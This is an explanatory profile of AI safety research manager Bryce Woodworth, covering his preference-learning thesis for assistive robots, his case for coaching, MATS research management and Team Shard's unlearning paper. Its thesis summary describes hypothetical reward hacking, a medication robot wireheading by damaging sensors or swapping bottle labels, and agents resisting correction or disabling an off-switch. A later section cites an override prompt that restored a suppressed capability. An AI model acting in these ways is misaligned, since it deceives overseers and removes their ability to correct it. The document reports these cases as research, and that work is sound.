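# Bryce Woodworth: AI safety research management at MATS

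## From assistive robotics to AI safety

Bryce Woodworth is a research manager at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a program that gives new AI safety researchers mentors, funding and staff support. He has supported Team Shard, a MATS research group, and co-authored its papers on removing capabilities from language models and on training models not to exploit flawed rewards. Earlier, as a graduate student, he studied robots that learn people's preferences.

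MATS describes itself as an educational research nonprofit. Participants, now called fellows and formerly scholars, join a "stream" under one or more mentors, many of them researchers at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week. Alex Turner, an independent researcher, and Alex Cloud, of Anthropic, mentor the Team Shard stream. It is named after shard theory, an account of how human values form, which Turner helped formulate. The methods on MATS's *Team Shard* page include steering vectors, which are added to a language model's internal activations as it runs to change its behavior.

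Little is publicly recorded about Woodworth's life before MATS. According to his MATS staff profile, he has a master's degree in computer science and engineering from UC San Diego, has worked as a software engineer and productivity coach, and founded effective altruism and AI safety groups in San Diego and Mountain View. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most for the resources spent. Woodworth writes on his EA Forum profile that he became involved in 2016. He was "earning to give" as an engineer, which means working in order to donate from his salary, and then left to spend about a year finding out whether he could make a career of coaching.

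Neither profile gives an employer's name from those years, or dates for the engineering, the coaching, the local groups or his arrival at MATS. The firm dates are 2018, for a conference paper, and 2020, for his master's thesis. In his forum profile, he mentions the degree and writes that he "recently" left his job, so he probably moved into coaching in 2020 or later. Neither profile connects his graduate research with his later work in AI safety.

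### Learning preferences by watching

The paper and the thesis came out of Laurel Riek's Healthcare Robotics Lab at UC San Diego. They concern a robot that would help an occupational therapist's clients in their own homes. The therapist sets the goals and the robot has to help a particular person meet them, which is hard because people differ. *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning* (Woodworth, 2020) describes two imaginary users, one who is hard of hearing and another who finds sudden loud noises upsetting, so the same spoken reminder needs a different volume for each.

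Researchers usually formalize such problems as reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward, which is set by a rule called the reward function. By trial and error, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. This approach depends on someone writing a reward function that captures what people want from the agent.

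Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behavior and works back to a reward function that would explain it. A robot that has inferred what the person wanted can make a new plan in an unfamiliar kitchen, where simply copying the person's behavior would be of little use. The method has had two difficulties from the start. First, many reward functions fit any given behavior. One that scores every state the same always fits, because it makes every action optimal. Second, people also behave suboptimally, and when they do, the true reward function may not be among those that fit.

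Standard versions of the method also treat each task separately. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) addressed this by splitting the reward into a task-specific part, R, which the agent knows, and a hidden part, θ, which belongs to the person and stays the same in every task. In their driving example, R rewards a car for completing a parallel park, while θ covers the courtesy of not boxing in neighboring cars. They presented the work partly as a contribution to AI safety, where earlier articles had often described misspecified rewards as a danger but offered little mathematics.

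How much the agent can learn about θ depends on who picks the tasks. If the agent picks them, it can offer the person a choice between staying in a state and leaving for a reference state worth zero, add a bonus or penalty for staying, and see what the person does. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so the number of demonstrations the agent needs grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error. If the agent doesn't pick the tasks, it may never see one that reveals some part of θ, but Amin and colleagues could still limit its mistakes. Their agent maintains an ellipsoid of candidate reward functions and acts on the one at the center. Whenever the person corrects it, it discards the half that conflicts with the correction and fits a new ellipsoid around the rest. With d features, it makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes.

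Woodworth kept the split but gave up two of the assumptions behind these results. The first concerned supervision. In the earlier model the person watches the robot, notices any policy that falls more than ε short of the best, and demonstrates the best one. A therapy client may not know what the best one is, especially if the robot is there to teach the exercise, and a robot on wheels cannot reproduce a human stretch anyway. The second was that the agent knows the task reward exactly, which amounts to knowing how much the person cares about each task. In Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, the reward in task i is instead

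θ + kᵢRᵢ

where the robot knows Rᵢ, the shape of the task reward, but not its weight kᵢ or the general preferences θ. It has to infer both from watching. They called this observational repeated inverse reinforcement learning.

The ellipsoid method needs corrections, so it does not apply in this relaxed setting, and Woodworth proved no comparable limit on mistakes there. His evidence that the inference is feasible is experimental. The robot must still be able to tell which task the person is doing.

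In one of the paper's examples, a robot watches someone do shoulder stretches and later helps them cook. Some invented numbers illustrate how the model would carry what it learns about a shoulder limitation from stretching to cooking. Suppose reaching overhead has a value of −2 in θ, and the therapist's advice gives an overhead stretch a task reward of 1. If the weight on that advice is 1, the stretch scores 1 − 2 = −1 and skipping it scores 0, so the person skips it. The robot sees only the skip, which would look the same from someone with healthy shoulders who mildly dislikes the stretch and ignores therapists. But if the person also avoids overhead movements on days when the advice is about wrists or toes, indifference to the shoulder advice cannot fully explain the behavior, and the robot should lower its estimate of the value of reaching overhead.

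Now the person cooks, and a finished meal has a task reward of 1 with an unknown weight k. One pan is on a high shelf and an equally good one is on the counter. Using the shelf pan scores k − 2 and using the counter pan scores k, so the counter pan is better whatever k is. The robot can therefore put things within reach before it has watched this person cook. If the only pan is on the shelf, cooking scores k − 2 and not cooking scores 0, so the better choice depends on k, which is how much the person wants the meal.

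A low value for reaching could mean either that the user cannot reach or that they would rather not. Woodworth thought the difference would seldom affect what the robot should do, but a therapist would want to know. He suggested that the robot could ask the user to try a diagnostic movement.

### The maximum-margin algorithm

To estimate θ and the weights, Woodworth adapted a maximum-margin method that Nathan Ratliff and colleagues had published in 2006. It begins by describing each state with a list of features, such as the muscles the person has worked so far, and summing them over a session with later states counting for less. Call the total for what the person did μᵢ, and the total for some alternative policy μᵢ(π). The model assumes that reward is linear in the features, so the score of any policy is the dot product of the reward vector with its total. The algorithm then minimizes

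‖θ‖² + B‖K − 1‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to the condition, for every task i and every alternative policy π, that

(θ + kᵢRᵢ)·μᵢ ≥ (θ + kᵢRᵢ)·μᵢ(π) + mᵢ(π) − ξᵢ

The condition requires the person's actual behavior to outscore every alternative by a margin m, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from what the person did. Without the margin, the best solution to the simpler one-task version would be a reward of zero everywhere, which describes a person with no preferences. The slack term ξᵢ allows for human error by letting behavior in task i fall short of the margin, with a penalty controlled by C. Of the remaining terms, the first favors simple preferences, and the second (K is the list of weights) keeps each weight near 1 unless the observations support a different value.

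This is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently, but this one has a constraint for every possible policy. The algorithm therefore adds constraints gradually. It solves the problem with a few alternative policies, finds the policy that looks best under the resulting estimate, adds it to the list the person's behavior must beat, and solves again.

### The exercise study

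Woodworth and colleagues tested the algorithm on exercises meant to prevent repetitive strain injury, with four participants aged 20 to 24, mostly students who spent their days sitting at computers. Each participant had about two sessions a day for one working week, alone with a Double, a robot with a screen on a wheeled stand of adjustable height. Each session began with written advice from a physical therapist about one of six problems, such as forward head posture or wrist tension. The participant then chose freely among 16 exercises, a standing and a non-standing version for each of eight body parts, and continued each for as long as they liked. The robot offered a break after five minutes and ended the session after ten.

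The model treated each set of advice as a task. The reward Rᵢ was positive when the participant completed the recommended exercises and zero otherwise. The weight kᵢ represented how much the advice influenced that participant, and θ represented their preferences independent of the advice. The robot's software recorded which muscle group the participant chose, how long they exercised it, and whether they stood.

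The team could not observe a person's true θ, so they used indirect measures. They gave the algorithm a participant's first n sessions and had it predict the duration of the next. The error fell as n grew, with diminishing returns. They also tracked the estimate of θ, which changed only slightly after the sixth iteration. Finally, they calculated how probable the participants' recorded choices were under the inferred rewards. This probability started at the level of random behavior, rose sharply after one iteration, and then rose more slowly. For one participant, the algorithm inferred a preference for standing and for back exercises.

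The duration test is the most informative of these because it involves sessions the algorithm had not seen. But the robot stopped every session at around ten minutes, which left durations little room to vary, and the team reported no comparison with a simple rule such as predicting the participant's average so far. Settling quickly shows that the algorithm reaches a stable answer, which could still be wrong. The paper does not mention holding back any choices for the probability score, so the score may largely measure fit to data the algorithm had already used. Every "new task" in the study was another round of stretching under different advice, so the study did not test the motivating example of transfer from exercise to cooking. The study had four healthy young participants and lasted one week, so it is best read as a sign that the method can work at all.

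In the thesis, Woodworth describes himself as the primary investigator and author of the paper. He writes that Teofilo Zosa programmed the robot's interaction, ran the experiment and collected the data. Riek and Zosa helped design the study, Francesco Ferrari and Zosa helped program the algorithm, and Ferrari helped analyze the results and compiled them into the paper.

### "Robustness and Safety"

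The background chapter of the thesis has a section with this title, which appears to be Woodworth's earliest published writing on AI safety. One of its references was accessed in December 2018, so he was reading this literature more than a year before the thesis appeared. He draws on research agendas by Dario Amodei and colleagues and by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and argues that safety becomes a different kind of problem once robots plan for themselves. An expert who specifies every action can check each one, but a robot that reasons its way to a goal can go wrong by taking actions that nobody specified.

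Some of the failures he covers start with the training data. He retells the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's anecdote about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks in photographs of forests but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. He focuses mostly on rewards, however. He describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling and repeatedly hitting the same point-scoring targets instead of finishing the race, and remarks that such behavior would be unacceptable in medicine. Designers often make this worse when they add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, as with a chess program that earns points for captures and learns to take pieces while losing games. In their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against such rewards altogether. Woodworth thought this might be too pessimistic, because Andrew Ng and colleagues had worked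 out in 1999 exactly when extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

His own example is a robot whose job is to get someone to take the right medication. With no human supervisor to confirm each dose, the designers might reward the robot whenever its internal estimate is that the user has taken the right pill. The robot could then get its reward by damaging its sensors or swapping the labels on the bottles, which researchers call wireheading. If the user tends to take pills at random whatever the robot does, tampering may be the more reliable way to get the reward.

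He also saw a problem with correcting a bad goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it, so a capable agent has a reason to resist correction or disable its off-switch. He cites work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on how to avoid this. If a robot is unsure of its own reward and treats the human as better informed, a human reaching for the switch is evidence that continuing would be a mistake, so the robot does better by letting the human turn it off.

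Woodworth claimed some of this benefit for his own model because his robot is also uncertain about the true reward and assumes that the person knows it better. He argued by analogy and gave no proof for his own setting. The exercise study did not test whether such a robot would accept correction, since the algorithm only predicted what participants would choose while the robot followed a fixed routine. Woodworth also wrote that uncertainty about the reward would not be enough, because faults could arise in any part of the system, including the reward function itself and the robot's estimate of the state it is in.

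## Developing talent and managing research

Woodworth (2022) gave his reasons for trying coaching in a short EA Forum note, posted on April 12 in *Bryce Woodworth's Quick takes*. He was living on savings at the time and posted the plan partly for feedback and partly to hold himself to it. The note is his fullest public argument for developing other people's talent, and much of what he describes resembles the job he later took at MATS.

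### The case for coaching

Woodworth started from the belief that many people in EA will, by default, achieve much less than they could. He thought this too obvious to need much discussion and invited anyone who disagreed to tell him. This claim is harder to check than he implied, because nobody can observe what a person would have achieved with better help. Some people fall short for reasons a coach can do little about, such as a lack of funding or suitable jobs.

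He also believed that cost-effective help exists. His main example was pair debugging, in which one person helps another talk through whatever is holding them back, much as two programmers might look for a fault in code. Woodworth found that the benefit of regular sessions far outweighed the cost, and many other people in EA had told him the same. Many people he knew wanted regular sessions but weren't getting them. He thought that someone who became reasonably good at debugging, and did nothing else, might do more good than in most other jobs. This is decent evidence of demand among his acquaintances, but people can feel helped without doing better work. Woodworth was holding practice conversations with people outside his usual circle, partly to find out how much he was helping them.

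His remaining premise was that training existing EA members seemed neglected. He had heard for years that a shortage of talent was the main limit on many EA causes. Yet most of the discussion he saw was about attracting talented people, or getting existing members to try more ambitious projects in case they were more capable than they realized. He pointed to the grants of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build up the movement, as a sign of this neglect, but gave no count of them.

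Woodworth wrote that the real reason for his choice was that coaching gave him the most joy and satisfaction, and that he had always preferred supporting roles. He saw that what he enjoyed conveniently matched what he thought valuable. He called this a red flag for motivated reasoning, and it was part of why he wanted to write down his intuitions.

He also asked why existing EA organizations had not already acted if the opportunity was so good. They might have looked into it and found little there. He answered that *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's book about when individuals can expect to do better than established institutions, had convinced him to act on his own beliefs anyway. That is a fair reason to spend a year of his own savings on a test, but it doesn't show whether the organizations were right. Woodworth's list of key uncertainties includes two points his argument depends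 on, the size of the gap between potential and actual impact and whether talent development is as tractable as he thought.

He hoped for counterarguments but got no public replies. Woodworth's forum page shows a single comment in the thread, which is the note itself.

The note barely covers what a coach should try to change in people, but a separate forum comment by Woodworth gives a hint. Responding to a claim that people differ little in their automatic, unconscious thinking, he wrote that almost all the differences he saw between people seemed to lie there, in intuition and pattern-matching. He added that if he turned out to be wrong, he would restructure much of his own effort at becoming more competent. His MATS biography similarly emphasizes "foundational habits and skills".

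### A break-even estimate

In the note, Woodworth imagined three highly skilled coaches running an intensive two-year program in which 12 people early in their careers build long-term skills. The 15 people would spend 30 person-years in total, or 2.5 per participant, which is 6.25% of a 40-year career (he wrote "<7%"). If the program raised each participant's lifetime impact by more than that, it would make up for the time everyone spent on it. He thought this ought to be achievable, and he had deliberately chosen a time-intensive design.

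Woodworth did not vary his assumptions. In the table below, only the first row is his.

| Assumption | Cost per participant, in person-years | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's time counts equally | 2.5 | 6.25% over 40 years |
| Only the coaches' time counts | 0.5 | 1.25% over 40 years |
| The coaches' time counts double | 3 | 7.5% over 40 years |
| The benefit fades after 10 years | 2.5 | 25% during those 10 years |

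The value of the coaches' time has little effect on the estimate, because each coach serves four participants. Most of what the program uses is the participants' own two years. Counting only the coaches' time makes sense if participants do as much useful work in the program as they would have done elsewhere, for example because they learn while working on real projects. The estimate depends much more on how long the benefit lasts, and Woodworth had no evidence about that.

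The estimate also leaves out what participants would have learned anyway. People early in their careers usually improve a good deal in two years of ordinary work. If that work alone would have raised their later impact by 5%, the program would have to raise it by more than 11% to be worthwhile. Woodworth did not include the cost of salaries and offices, or allow for participants who later leave the field. The true figure would be hard to learn even after running such a program, because a 6% gain over a lifetime would be undetectable among 12 people whose careers differ for many other reasons.

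Three months later, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry critiqued a similar estimate by the philosopher Christian Tarsney for a Red Team Challenge organized by Training for Good. Tarsney's paper on longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a high priority, modeled the value of preventing human extinction. In his model, the value of civilization can grow over time, but the chance that an unrelated event, such as an asteroid strike, has already wiped out the intervention's effect also grows.

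Friedman and colleagues objected that the model starts counting such events only after 1,000 years, so it assumes the effect lasts until then, which is what a skeptic would doubt. They also thought that Tarsney's treatment of uncertainty made the case look stronger than it was, and that his decision rule gave too much weight to tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Another of their concerns was that people tend to overestimate the value of projects they like. Woodworth had raised the same worry about himself in April.

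### What a research manager does

Research managers at MATS do some of this coaching for people already working on a research project. MATS introduced the role in winter 2023–24 to replace "scholar support", which had relied on fellows asking for help. In the comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, one research manager thought the new system was more valuable because managers offered help to every fellow in a stream without waiting for problems.

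In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes describes the work from the London office in 2025. It centers on a weekly meeting of about 30 minutes with each fellow. The two review progress and well-being, discuss results, look for weaknesses in proposed experiments, set goals for the following week and decide what the fellow needs from the next meeting with the mentor. Follow-up takes roughly another hour per fellow, though this varies. A manager might comment on a draft paper, prepare notes for the mentor with anything sensitive removed, or sort out a fellow's access to computing. Managers also discuss career options, read job and grant applications and hold practice interviews. Some fellows want little of this help, and for them the job can be just a weekly check on progress.

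The mentor supervises the research. If an experiment gives an ambiguous result, the mentor says what it might mean and which experiment would settle it. The manager is more likely to ask whether there is time to run that experiment before a conference deadline, who will do it, and whether the fellow has told the mentor about a problem that is delaying the work. The boundary is loose, and Holmes sometimes advised on research direction too, with more room to do so during the extension. Holmes found that a deep technical understanding wasn't always necessary. A manager who knows a project only as "The Project With Alice" can still ask useful questions about priorities and collaboration.

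Holmes also had to make a conscious effort to criticize. A fellow who gets plenty of support but little challenge early on can end up running experiments that reveal nothing.

In *Research Manager*, a job description from October 2026, MATS asks for two to five years' experience in areas such as project management, technical research or mentoring. Managers may specialize in theory, engineering, management or communication. Woodworth has a background in both coaching and software engineering, which MATS lists among the desirable backgrounds.

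People have disagreed about how much managers should do for fellows. Commenting on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a reader suggested that fellows should gradually take over writing the progress reports that managers sent to mentors, since researchers need to learn how to communicate with their supervisors. A staff member agreed that the skill was important but was reluctant to spend much time on it during the ten-week main program, when fellows are rushing to finish a project. Managers at MATS often have to choose between helping the project now and teaching the fellow to manage without help. The long-term program in Woodworth's note would have had time for both.

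### Woodworth's present role

In December 2025, Woodworth's title was Senior Research Manager. According to a MATS job description from that month, people in that role initially lead three or four other managers. They meet each manager weekly, follow the progress of the team's fellows and tell the research director which fellows or projects are having problems. They are also responsible for their team's results, which MATS measures by feedback from fellows and mentors and by whether fellows complete required milestones. Some continue to support fellows directly. When Holmes took on a senior role, direct research management fell to less than half of Holmes's working week.

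By June 2026, MATS's page *Bryce Woodworth* listed his title as Research Management Regional Lead, though the biography below it still described him as a research manager. MATS does not explain there what a regional lead does or name his region. MATS's page *Zohreh Shams* lists the same title for a manager in London, so Woodworth probably leads the American side. He was still on the MATS research management team in November 2026.

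### Evidence that the support works

Most of the evidence on research management at MATS comes from the program's surveys of its own participants. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* covers a program of 63 fellows. The median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more and gaining 10 productive hours because of research management, and valued the service at $1,000. The median mentor also reported accomplishing 10% more, reported gaining 4 productive hours, and valued the service at $3,000.

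Woodworth's method of counting person-time gives a rough sense of whether that is enough. Ten fellows who each get 10% more done add up to one extra fellow, so a manager with ten fellows would offset their own time before counting any benefit to mentors. MATS's figures for senior managers' teams imply 5 to 21 fellows per manager, so this is at least plausible.

However, the survey answers are hard to reconcile. A tenth of ten weeks' full-time work is about 40 hours, four times what the median fellow reported gaining. Both answers could be right if managers mostly helped fellows choose better things to work on. Fellows may also have been guessing, since none of them had done the same program without a manager. If the 10 hours were the whole benefit, a manager would need about 40 fellows for the hours gained to match the manager's own ten weeks of work.

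Participants liked research management somewhat less than MATS as a whole. When asked how likely they were to recommend each, fellows gave research management an average of 7.9 out of 10 and the program 9.2. Mentors gave research management 7.7 and the program 8.2.

The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who continued their projects from April to July 2024. MATS reported that research managers were more helpful in the extension than in the main program, and attributed much of the difference to mentors being less involved. Many fellows praised the emotional support, accountability and project management. Others did not know how to use a manager, especially junior fellows who had rarely worked with one, and some feedback was that managers should be more proactive. These findings are based on 16 survey responses, follow-up with 18 fellows and discussions with staff.

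About 75% of the extension fellows published their work in some form. Managers can take only part of the credit, because MATS chose these fellows partly for their mentors' endorsements and the quality of their research plans, and the mentors continued to advise them. Three of the 18 fellows in the follow-up were unemployed about five months after the program. MATS attributed this partly to failures in its own career support, but also to there being more interested researchers than safety jobs. This is a problem for Woodworth's 2022 argument, because better training achieves less when trained people cannot find work.

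Team Shard's mentors are more involved than most. According to MATS, Turner and Cloud each meet with every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, and the whole team has a weekly lunch. A manager there probably needs to fill in as a research supervisor less often and can concentrate on keeping the team organized.

### Authorship and contributions

Team Shard's unlearning paper, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), describes Woodworth in its contribution notes as the project's research manager. He organized and ran the team's research meetings, coordinated logistics and helped the team communicate and work together. He also did some copy-editing and gave feedback on presentation and clarity. These duties are close to those in MATS's job description, which mentions that some managers have become co-authors of papers they supported.

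Woodworth's co-authors were Bruce Lee, Addie Foote, Alex Infanger, Leni Shor, Harish Kamath, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, Cloud and Turner. According to the notes, all nine, including Woodworth, contributed to the early development of the ideas. The notes list no experiments or code by Woodworth, and the paper does not mark him as a core contributor. Cloud suggested the paper's central combination of methods, and Goldman-Wetzler produced the first positive results. Lee carried out most of the reported experiments and wrote most of the later sections, while Foote ran the tests involving hazardous knowledge. The team called Woodworth's support "essential" in the notes, but its own statement cannot show how the project would have gone without him.

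The entry *Woodworth, Bryce* in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists the unlearning paper at NeurIPS 2025 and his 2018 paper on assistive robots. He also wrote *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* with Jacob Drori, Luke Marks, Cloud and Turner. This ICLR 2026 paper, listed in ML Anthology's *Marks, Luke*, is about how training on a model's outputs affects the readability of its reasoning. Woodworth is also an author of the team's paper on recontextualization.

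## Removing capabilities from language models

The unlearning paper that Woodworth supported as research manager is about the gap between what a language model does and what someone could quickly train it to do. A model can stop answering questions about a subject while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, still hold most of what it needs to answer them. Lee and colleagues found that this gap can remain even when a model's outputs look exactly right, and that training a fresh network on those outputs largely closes it.

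### Suppression and removal

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples. Most unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning. The developer collects a "forget set" that demonstrates the unwanted capability and a "retain set" that demonstrates what the model should still do, then trains the model to do worse on the forget set while still doing well on the retain set.

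This usually appears to work, but if someone fine-tunes the model on the unwanted subject again, the capability often returns within a few steps, far sooner than a new model could learn it. Researchers take this as evidence that the method suppressed the capability without removing it, and these relearning tests have become the main measure of "robust" unlearning.

The difference between suppressing a capability and removing it matters most for models with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune. It also matters for models that stay on a company's servers, because a clever prompt can sometimes bring out a suppressed capability but not a missing one. In a June 2025 forum post, Lee and colleagues added that a misaligned AI would be less dangerous if it lacked strategic knowledge, such as how data centers are secured.

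The most reliable known way to remove a capability is to filter the unwanted material out of the pretraining data and train from scratch. A model trained on perfectly filtered data is called an oracle. Developers can rarely build one because they would have to label an enormous amount of text accurately, but researchers can build one by choosing data in which the wanted and unwanted parts are easy to tell apart.

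### Matching the oracle

Lee and colleagues did this in two settings. In the first, they aimed to remove Korean and keep English. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an oracle with the same architecture on the English alone. In the second, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on all four arithmetic operations mixed with English text, and an oracle of the same size on only addition and subtraction.

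They then trained each ordinary model to imitate its oracle by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's predictions. If the teacher gives "mat" a 60% chance of being the next word and "sofa" 20%, the student learns to reproduce both numbers, whichever word actually comes next in the text. Training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for each possible token and q is the student's. It is zero only when the two agree completely, and here it fell almost to zero. The team also distilled each oracle into a randomly initialized network, which had the same architecture but had not yet learned anything.

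This gave them three models that behaved almost identically and were all bad at Korean. They trained each one on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, at ten different learning rates. At each point in training, they used the result from whichever rate had recovered the most. The model that had previously been good at Korean relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialized student took about as long as the oracle. Multiplication and division followed the same pattern.

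A toy network with two weights, u and v, shows how models with the same outputs can learn at such different speeds. Its output is u × v, and the unwanted skill is producing a 1. Earlier training left v at 5, and suppression then set u to 0, so the output is 0. A fresh network trained to imitate that output also has u = 0, but its v is still at its small starting value of 0.1. Fine-tuning then trains both networks toward an output of 1, using gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.04. The first step adds 0.04 × v to u and leaves v unchanged. In the first network, u becomes 0.2 and the output becomes 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the skill is back after one step. In the second, u becomes 0.004 and the output is 0.0004.

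Lee's explanation for the real models is similar: imitating the oracle changed the weights enough to alter the outputs but left the structure behind Korean mostly in place, so fine-tuning only had to reconnect it. This is a natural inference, but the experiment measured relearning speed and did not examine that structure directly. The toy setting is also an easy case for removal, because English and Korean share little vocabulary, while hazardous and ordinary biology overlap much more.

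### Ordinary unlearned models as teachers

A developer who already had an oracle would not need unlearning, so the team replaced the oracle with models that had gone through one of three ordinary unlearning methods. GradDiff increases the model's prediction error on the forget set while reducing it on the retain set. MaxEnt trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on the forget set. RMU pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when the model reads forget text and holds them near their original values when it reads retain text.

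Lee and colleagues distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student, using the original pretraining text with no labels. That text included plenty of Korean, but the teacher's predictions for it were useless. They compared this to an algebra class whose teacher pretends not to know algebra. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

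The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic setting. The RMU teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU student still resisted relearning more than its teacher, but much less than the oracle.

Distillation can remove only what the teacher's predictions do not reveal. In a separate experiment, the team applied unlearning to a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and then distilled the model, but the student was still vulnerable to relearning. Removing the sensitive text from the distillation data does not reliably fix this. In the comments on the forum post, the team gave the example of a company with data centers in two places, one of them secret. Even if the developer deletes every sentence about the secret location, a harmless sentence about the other remains.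 When a teacher that knows both locations predicts the place name in that sentence, it gives both a high probability, and the student learns both.

*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) tests for this leak using random data, which has no pattern to generalize from. The researchers found that a teacher model's probabilities on some examples could still pass on what it had memorized about others.

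*DUET* (2026) also provides some outside evidence for distillation. Researchers used a written instruction to stop a model from answering questions about Harry Potter. A second prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions raised its score from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's 40. The same prompt raised the score of a model distilled from the instructed one only from 6.0 to 7.3. However, this tested prompts, which are a weaker attack than fine-tuning.

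### UNDO

Distilling into a random network costs about as much as a new pretraining run, at least in these experiments. The team's cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), damages the unlearned model partway and then repairs it by distillation, with the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. The damage follows the formula

perturbed weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise

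where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy and β scales the noise. The noise comes from a distribution that developers use to initialize new networks. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the result is a new random network.

Take a single weight of 0.5, a noise value of −0.3 and β = 0.1, the setting in most of the small-model experiments:

- α = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.400 − 0.006 = 0.394
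- α = 0.6 gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.200 − 0.018 = 0.182

Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weight. This fits the team's finding that α mattered much more than β, and that shrinking alone (β = 0) could also work.

Lee and colleagues repaired each damaged model until it regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it had gone through the pretraining data once. More heavily damaged models took longer to repair and were slower to relearn the removed capability. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, while in arithmetic it improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55. They reported that UNDO, at its strongest setting, was as robust as full data filtering while using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The compute figure is a ratio of training steps, so it leaves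 out the compute used to run the teacher at every step.

UNDO also resisted relearning better than three other methods designed for robustness, after both 40 and 500 steps. Those methods need far less compute, so the result is most relevant to a developer willing to use more compute for stronger removal.

It is less clear whether many developers would spend that much compute. Fabien, a commenter on the forum post who works on unlearning, liked the idea but called the UNDO results underwhelming. Fabien thought one might have hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1% of pretraining compute, whereas UNDO needed about 30% to get halfway from ordinary unlearning to data filtering. The team replied that no such trade-off had existed before and that their test was severe. Even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division in that test.

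They also warned against treating the percentages as fixed. A commenter had expected full distillation to take about a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and the team was also surprised that it took so much more. One of their guesses was that they had stopped pretraining early, which would make retraining from scratch seem to need unusually little compute. Fabien later agreed that a light UNDO run could be a useful trial before a compute-heavy full distillation.

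Fabien also objected to the labeling advantage, since a developer could label a small sample, train a classifier on it, and use it to filter the rest. The team answered that filtering requires predicting which text will produce a capability, while unlearning lets a developer keep adjusting the model until it behaves correctly and then distill it. Fabien doubted that observed behavior was a good enough guide, because a model with shallow unlearning might look fine in use and still leak the capability on the relevant pretraining text. Labeling 0.01% of the data takes far less work than labeling all of it by hand, but the team did not compare UNDO with this kind of automatic filter.

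### The test on Gemma-2-2B

For a more realistic test, the team used Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They tried to remove knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then tested several ways of relearning it and reported the most successful. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88 points on average. With that loss included, UNDO's trade-off was about the same as the other methods'.

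Lee and colleagues blamed a shortage of training data. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google had used for pretraining, which was too little to repair heavy damage. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After damage and repair, it scored 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at α = 0.35 and 25% at α = 0.6. Guessing would also score 25%, because each question has four options. They therefore used α = 0.25, although their small-model comparisons had used 0.6. In the language setting, repairing damage at 0.6 had taken about 35% of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what they used.

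This explanation is plausible, but the team lacked the resources to test it. A direct test would fix α at 0.6 and distill the same model on 3 billion, 30 billion and 300 billion tokens. If the explanation is right, MMLU scores should recover with more tokens while the hazardous knowledge stays slow to relearn. If that knowledge becomes easy to relearn as MMLU scores recover, the more likely problem is that it overlaps too much with ordinary science and programming. The team also lacked Gemma's original training text and had to use other data, which may have covered less. Repeating the experiment on a model with a public pretraining corpus would separate the effect of too little data from the effect of the wrong data.

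### Can robust unlearning be cheap?

Lee drew a more pessimistic lesson in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal post from shortly before the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Lee argued that training builds whatever structure helps with prediction, and that each part of this structure supports many behaviors, so removing one capability means rebuilding much of the rest. On this view, removal takes more work the more structure has to change, and the search for a robust method that takes little work may be misguided. Lee suspected that no such method would work on a normally trained model.

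Lee said that robust removal appears to require sufficient damage, but that this is not enough on its own. The developer still has to restore the wanted behavior and check that the unwanted capability stays gone. Suppression may be enough where the risk is modest or the attacker is weak. For more serious cases, Lee recommended unlearning just before distillation, since companies already distill large models into smaller ones to save money.

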